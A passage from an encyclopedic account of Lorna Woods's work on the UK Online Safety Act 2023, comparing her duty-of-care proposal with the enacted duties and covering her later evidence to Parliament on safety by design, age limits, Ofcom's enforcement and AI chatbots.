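Carnegie UK's own account is less consistent. Its programme page, *Online Harms And A Statutory Duty Of Care (archive)*, says that its approach "remains at the core of the Online Safety Bill", but its analysts had complained in 2021 that the overarching duty was missing. Clement-Jones told the Lords at the second reading in 2023 that the Bill had "diverged a long way" from the White Paper, according to Parallel Parliament's record.

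### Proposal and Act compared

Several parts of the proposal survived in the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom is the regulator, companies have to assess risks before harm occurs, and the Act covers small services as well as large ones. The heading of Part 3 includes the phrase "duties of care".

Woods and Perrin proposed one duty to prevent foreseeable harm, but the Act has separate duties about illegal content and content harmful to children, and others that protect journalism, news publishers and content of democratic importance. The opening section says that services should be "safe by design", which is the closest the Act comes to a general duty. But that section describes what the other duties are for, and a company that ignored it would be in breach only if it had also broken one of them.

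The two schemes differ most over adults. Suppose the viewer of the self-harm videos described earlier is 19 instead of 14. Under the 2019 proposal, the company would still have to consider whether its recommender was harming her. Under the Act, a video that encourages serious self-harm is illegal and the company has to deal with it. If the videos are bleak but lawful, the largest services must offer her tools to filter what she sees and must apply their own rules. Carnegie UK wanted the filters switched on by default. Parkinson described them at third reading as tools for adults to use "if they choose".

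The version that ministers dropped in 2022 would only have made the largest services assess the risks to adults and state in their terms how they treated such content. It would not have required them to remove it. Clement-Jones blamed "a very small number" of people in the governing party for the change. They were concerned about free expression, which was reasonable given the risk that services would remove too much. But the change left the Act weakest against the kind of harm that a systems-based approach was supposed to address, where no single post is unlawful but the feed as a whole is dangerous.

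Woods won the argument over who should write the codes. Ofcom drafts them all, so the Home Secretary doesn't write rules about speech. She lost the argument over their role in compliance. Wright told MPs in May 2019 that companies would have to comply with the duty of care and would have no separate duty to comply with the codes. But under the Act, a company that adopts the measures in a code is treated as complying with the related duty. A cautious company will therefore follow the code, even if its own service has hazards that Ofcom left out.

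### One duty or several

Woods returned to the missing general duty in April 2024, when Australia was reviewing its own online safety law. She wrote an article for The Policymaker with Rys Farthing, a director of the think tank Reset Australia. *The dangers of pluralisation* urged Australia to adopt a single duty and avoid the British arrangement.

Part of their case is that duties about content leave gaps. "Dark patterns", interfaces designed to trick people into choices they would not otherwise make, do harm without involving any particular type of content. The Network made the same point to the Australian review, citing the 1966 coal mine disaster that killed nearly 150 people in the Welsh village of Aberfan. Mine safety law at the time protected mine workers, and none were hurt, so it did not cover the disaster. Parliament later passed the Health and Safety at Work Act, with its general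 duties.

Farthing and Woods also argued that a general duty applies to decisions a company makes before anyone has posted anything, such as how its recommender will work and how many moderators to hire. A duty tied to content, they wrote, makes the company assess its systems after the content has arrived. This is overstated, because a company can foresee that a recommender will sometimes promote self-harm videos without having seen one, and the Act requires a fresh risk assessment before any significant change to a service's design. Their third point is more persuasive. Once a law is organised by content, people argue about what companies will take down, as happened in Parliament.

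The article's table of duties in the UK Act wrongly includes adult risk assessments and duties to protect adults' online safety, which resemble the ones ministers had removed. In their place, the enacted version has only assessments and duties about "user empowerment", meaning the filtering tools. Correcting the error makes the Act look even less like the proposal.

There is a good case for specific duties, however. They let companies and users find out what the law requires, which Graham Smith worried a general duty would not do. They also let elected politicians decide which lawful speech the regime affects, and a regulator can prove a breach more easily when the statute names what a company failed to do. In *Duty of care*, the Open Rights Group saw little future for the broad version, because it would disappoint the people demanding action if drawn narrowly and become a means of "wide-scale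 Internet censorship" if its threshold were low. Woods's own evidence to the Lords committee in 2026 gives the specific approach some support. She said Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act names, and a regulator that cautious might have done even less with a general duty alone.

The Carnegie team's 2021 request allowed for some of this by keeping the specific duties and adding a general one above them. Companies would have detailed rules for known harms and a fallback for new ones, which is a better design than either a bare general duty or the Act as passed. It would not satisfy Smith, because a company facing an unlisted harm would again be under the vague duty he objected to.

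Australia's reviewer, Delia Rickard, recommended a duty on services "to take reasonable steps to address and prevent foreseeable harms", according to UTS (2026). The Australian government announced a "digital duty of care" in November 2024 but did not respond to her review in full until April 2026. Rickard's wording is closer to what Woods and Perrin proposed in 2019 than anything in the UK Act is.

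## Advisory work and evidence to Parliament since the Act

In Britain, Woods turned to how Ofcom should interpret and apply the Act. She has done much of this work as an expert adviser to a network that grew out of the Carnegie UK programme. Reset, a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, funds the network. The University of Essex profile calls the network the Online Safety Act Implementation Network, but by November 2026 Woods was introducing herself to peers as adviser to the "Online Safety Network".

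Woods signs some of the Network's publications, while others carry only the Network's name. The ten-point plan for strengthening the Act, which the Network published in January 2026, is best treated as the Network's position. Smith describes it as more extensive than the amendments he reviewed that November, most of which came from Ofcom. Baroness Kidron also advises the Network, and she and Woods took different views in March 2026 on banning children from social media, so neither adviser's evidence can be taken as the Network's view.

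### Safety by design

Woods interprets the Act in *Safety by Design*, an explainer she wrote for the Network. The Act uses the phrase "safe by design" in section 1(3) but never defines it, and Woods accepts that the section adds no new duties. She argues that the Act's duties should be read in light of that section, so that a company must at least design for safety to meet them.

She has two authorities for this. In the *Quintavalle* case, the judges said that courts should interpret a statute to give effect to Parliament's purpose. In July 2023 Lord Parkinson, the minister, told the Lords that the Bill would require services to take a safety by design approach. But he also said that the new opening section introduced no new concepts and accurately summarised the rest of the Bill, which makes his speech less helpful to her. A company could reply that the detailed duties already contain all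 the safe design that Parliament wanted.

To work out what "by design" should mean, Woods looked at fields that have used the idea for longer. Under "privacy by design", which Ann Cavoukian developed, engineers build privacy into a product from the start and make it the default setting. Product safety law requires producers to sell only safe products and to test samples for risks. Woods drew an order of steps from these models: reduce the hazard, then manage what remains, and rely on remedies only as a last resort. She put this more strictly to MPs in March 2026, saying that a company should manage a hazard only after it has exhausted the ways of reducing it.

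Live streaming by children shows how the order works. Strangers can watch a child's broadcast, send gifts and post comments. A company following Woods's order would first ask whether children need to broadcast to strangers at all. If so, it would limit the gifts and comments, and use reports and takedowns only for whatever still went wrong. Woods told the MPs that Ofcom had consulted on limiting the audience's interaction with a child but not on limiting the streaming itself. Ofcom could answer that the strangers' messages are the hazard, so blocking them is already the first step. The order doesn't define the hazard, and a company will usually prefer the narrower definition.

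The approach also implies that some popular measures are not enough on their own. Tools that let users filter what they see leave users responsible for their own safety. A service may adopt age checks to avoid revisiting the rest of its design, and Woods wrote that "safety through exclusion of vulnerable groups is insufficient". She thought companies should test their products as part of risk assessment, including by deliberately trying to misuse them, and should keep testing even when they have changed nothing.

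Woods did not claim that services must put safety above everything else, and she doubted that they could. Anonymity, for instance, protects some users but exposes others to abuse. She also left open whether there is any benchmark for minimum safety, which is a practical problem for Ofcom. As Smith points out, Schedule 4 of the Act requires the measures in a code of practice to be clear and detailed enough for companies to understand what they involve. Ofcom would therefore have to turn "reduce the hazard first" into specific instructions about particular features.

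Campaigners have taken up the idea. A joint civil society briefing, the 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), cited the explainer and complained that Ofcom's measures did not address several features despite evidence that those features facilitate harm. The 5Rights Foundation's *Safety by Design Code of Practice* is intended to supply the missing detail, within the framework of the Act and Ofcom's existing codes. Its published summary names no author, so it is not evidence that Woods drafted the code. The 5Rights code has no legal effect, unlike Ofcom's codes.

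### Age limits for social media

On 11 March 2026 Woods gave evidence to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, who were considering whether to bar under-16s from having social media accounts, as Australia had recently done (*Social media age restrictions*, 2026). She did not reject every age limit. She pointed out that a "ban" could mean making companies enforce their existing minimum ages, setting a minimum age by law, or taking a product off the market until its maker proves it safe.

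She worried most that a ban would draw attention away from enforcing the Act. She preferred to make at least some products safer for every age group. When an MP asked about the "cliff edge" teenagers would face at the permitted age, she asked why the law should create a cliff instead of "an age-appropriate slope". She said that adults are vulnerable too, and that better protection for everyone would make the change less abrupt.

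Woods also said that the effect of any ban would depend heavily on which services it covered. Australia had left out WhatsApp and many games. Its eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the same committee that one reason was to avoid cutting off young people in vulnerable groups, some of whom felt more themselves online. Woods thought the exemptions might have undermined the ban, because children could move to services they already used, where the problems already existed, without having to search the dark web.

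Woods's most distinctive argument to the committee was that, under human rights law, a restriction on expression is disproportionate if it fails to achieve its aim. People usually read the proportionality rule as a warning against going too far. If a restriction failed, children would lose some of their freedom to communicate without gaining any protection.

That argument is legally sound, but it doesn't mean a government must drop a ban. Ministers could instead extend the ban to messaging and games, which might make it more effective while restricting far more speech. Whether the argument succeeds against a particular ban depends on how well the ban works, and in March there was little evidence on that. Inman Grant said platforms had deactivated or restricted 4.7 million accounts held by under-16s in the first two days, in a country with about 2.5 million children aged eight to 15. Many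 children must have had several accounts, and the total doesn't show how many soon opened new ones. Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, who is evaluating the Australian law, said his team would follow about 4,100 children and their parents for several years.

Kidron, on the same panel, argued for backing a ban anyway. She said she had never supported one before, but had recently voted for one in the Lords and would do so again the following week. The Act had taken eight years and its codes another two, she said, and the government was still consulting while parents, doctors, teachers and police asked for help. She also used live streaming as her example. Ofcom recognised it as a serious risk, but its code had no measure on it, so a company could let children stream and still comply with the Act.

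Kidron would have preferred to deny companies access to children until they met safety requirements, which was close to one of the options Woods had listed. They agreed about most of what companies should do, and Kidron herself said a ban would be useless if the government failed to deal with enforcement and chatbots. They disagreed about whether to support a blunt ban in the meantime. Kidron had the stronger argument about urgency, since Woods's preference for enforcing the Act depends on a regulator that both of them thought was doing too little. But Woods had reason to worry that a ban would be a distraction. In October Ofcom's chair told MPs that the regulator would need more resources for online safety, particularly because of the ban.

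The government has since gone ahead. Ofcom's *UK and Australia join forces to better protect citizens online* (2026) announced a partnership between the two countries' regulators on 23 November, as Britain prepared to restrict accounts for under-16s. The ban's scope was still uncertain that month. According to Smith, a minister said it would cover user-to-user platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post material and have an algorithm. The Culture Secretary suggested it might also cover online marketplaces with messaging.

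### Ofcom's record and its reply

By autumn 2026 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee had opened an inquiry into the Act's implementation. In its notice for a session with Ofcom executives, the committee noted criticism of the regulator as "slow" and "reactive". In October Ofcom reported no significant change in the harm children were suffering from social media, according to William's (2026) *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*. The research covered roughly the first nine months after the children's duties came into force in July 2025.

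On 3 November Baroness Keeley, chair of the Communications and Digital Committee, asked Woods and three other witnesses whether the framework now needed fundamental reform. Woods said it should stay, because a law based on principles, which makes companies examine what they are developing, can cope with products that nobody foresaw. She said an entirely new regime would give companies less reason to comply with the present one and would take time to come into effect. She also thought it was hard to judge the Act when enforcement had barely begun. The committee's transcript is uncorrected and the witnesses had not yet had a chance to check it, so her exact wording is provisional.

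Nine months is a short time in which to judge the Act, though supporters of almost any new law could say that it is too early to judge it. Sir Jeremy Wright, the former Secretary of State, argued at the same session that harms were multiplying, so an unchanged level might mean that the Act was keeping pace. That is possible, but a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the Act, so it doesn't strongly support either Wright or the Act's critics.

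Woods was more critical of Ofcom. She said she had assumed, perhaps wrongly, that it would go further without explicit direction in the legislation. The codes concentrate on effective takedown systems and "highly effective" age checks, both of which the Act specifically requires. "Maybe the regulator was at sea," she said. Damian Collins, the former chair of the Joint Committee on the draft Bill, made the more serious accusation that Ofcom had misread section 10, which in his view obliges companies to look for illegal content and stop users from reaching it, without waiting for a complaint.

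Ofcom's explanation is mostly that its work takes time. In written evidence quoted by Smith, it said it has to consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond to its decisions. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that Ofcom needs codes in place before it can measure companies against them, and has to do that before it can enforce anything. He said in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that staff had spent a year and a half writing codes. Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that week two Ofcom lawyers were in court against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

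Ofcom also blames the limits of its powers. It can ask a court for "business disruption measures", which cut off a service's income or block it in the UK. But Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety group, told the Lords committee in *Online Safety Act* that Ofcom can start the process only while a service is still in breach. A site can avoid an order by blocking UK visitors, even if it could easily let them back in, and Ofcom can't obtain one just because a company hasn't paid a fine. Griffiths suggested changing both rules. He also asked the committee to consider giving Ofcom the power to require urgent action itself, because even an improved court process would not be especially quick.

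This explains the delay better than it explains what Ofcom put in the codes, since consultation takes time whether a measure concerns takedown or the design of a recommender system. The lawsuits may explain more of the content. A regulator facing 50 lawyers can defend a measure that Parliament named more easily than one it inferred from a general aim, and Cheshire said Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases". If that is the reason, Woods's complaint is partly about the Act, and Parliament would have to give the direction she had expected Ofcom not to need.

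The latest changes to the codes fit her description fairly well. Ofcom opened its consultation on additional safety measures in June 2025, and more than 16 months later the minister laid amendments to four codes, and one new code, before Parliament. According to *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the amended and new codes recommend that services detect child abuse images by matching them against a database of known material and by looking for new ones. They also recommend that services ban users who share such images and remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds.

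The measure on feeds changes how a service works, while the others are mostly about finding and removing material or punishing users. The new code is about "proactive technologies", and Woods had noted in her explainer that people who regulate the internet tend to use "proactive" to mean upload filters. In privacy by design, it means making product choices before any harm occurs. She has never objected to removing child abuse images, so the new measures don't conflict with her approach, but they leave most of it untried. The House of Commons Library expects the Act to be fully in force by mid-2027.

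### Pornography, advertising and AI

Woods has also continued to write about how the Act deals with pornography and advertising, two subjects that fit awkwardly in a law designed mainly for content that users share with each other. She published "Pornography, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Need for Further Reform" in the *Journal of Media Law* in 2024 with Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham, and Alexandros Antoniou. She and McGlynn had written a report on pornography and the Bill in 2022. She and Antoniou published "Advertising and the Online Safety Act 2023" in the same journal in 2026.

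Her work on AI began with automated moderation, in which platforms use software to find, rank and remove posts. She chaired an expert working group on content moderation and AI for the media freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). She and 12 co-authors wrote *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression*, a 2022 policy manual. The University of Essex publication list does not show which parts she wrote.

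Chatbots raise a different problem because one that only answers the person typing to it is not a user-to-user service, though one that searches the web may count as a search service. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that two thirds of adults use them too, and that both children and adults were turning to them for companionship.

At the March hearing, an MP asked about companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend and which she said could cut people off from everyone else. Kidron called them an emergency and said that Woods had "done more work on this", apparently meaning how to future-proof the Act. The chair moved on before Woods could answer. Woods's explainer on safety by design mentions generative AI only in passing. In it, she asks whether developers can ever retire early models they released as open source without sufficient security features,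 since a company may be unable to recall a product it has given away.

Smith reports that ministers already have powers to bring AI-generated illegal content within the Act through secondary legislation, and that there are plans to cover AI services in their own right. These powers and plans show a limit to what Woods told the Lords about future-proofing. Broad principles can deal with a new feature on a service the Act already covers, but they can't deal with a new kind of service outside its scope until Parliament or a minister extends the law.
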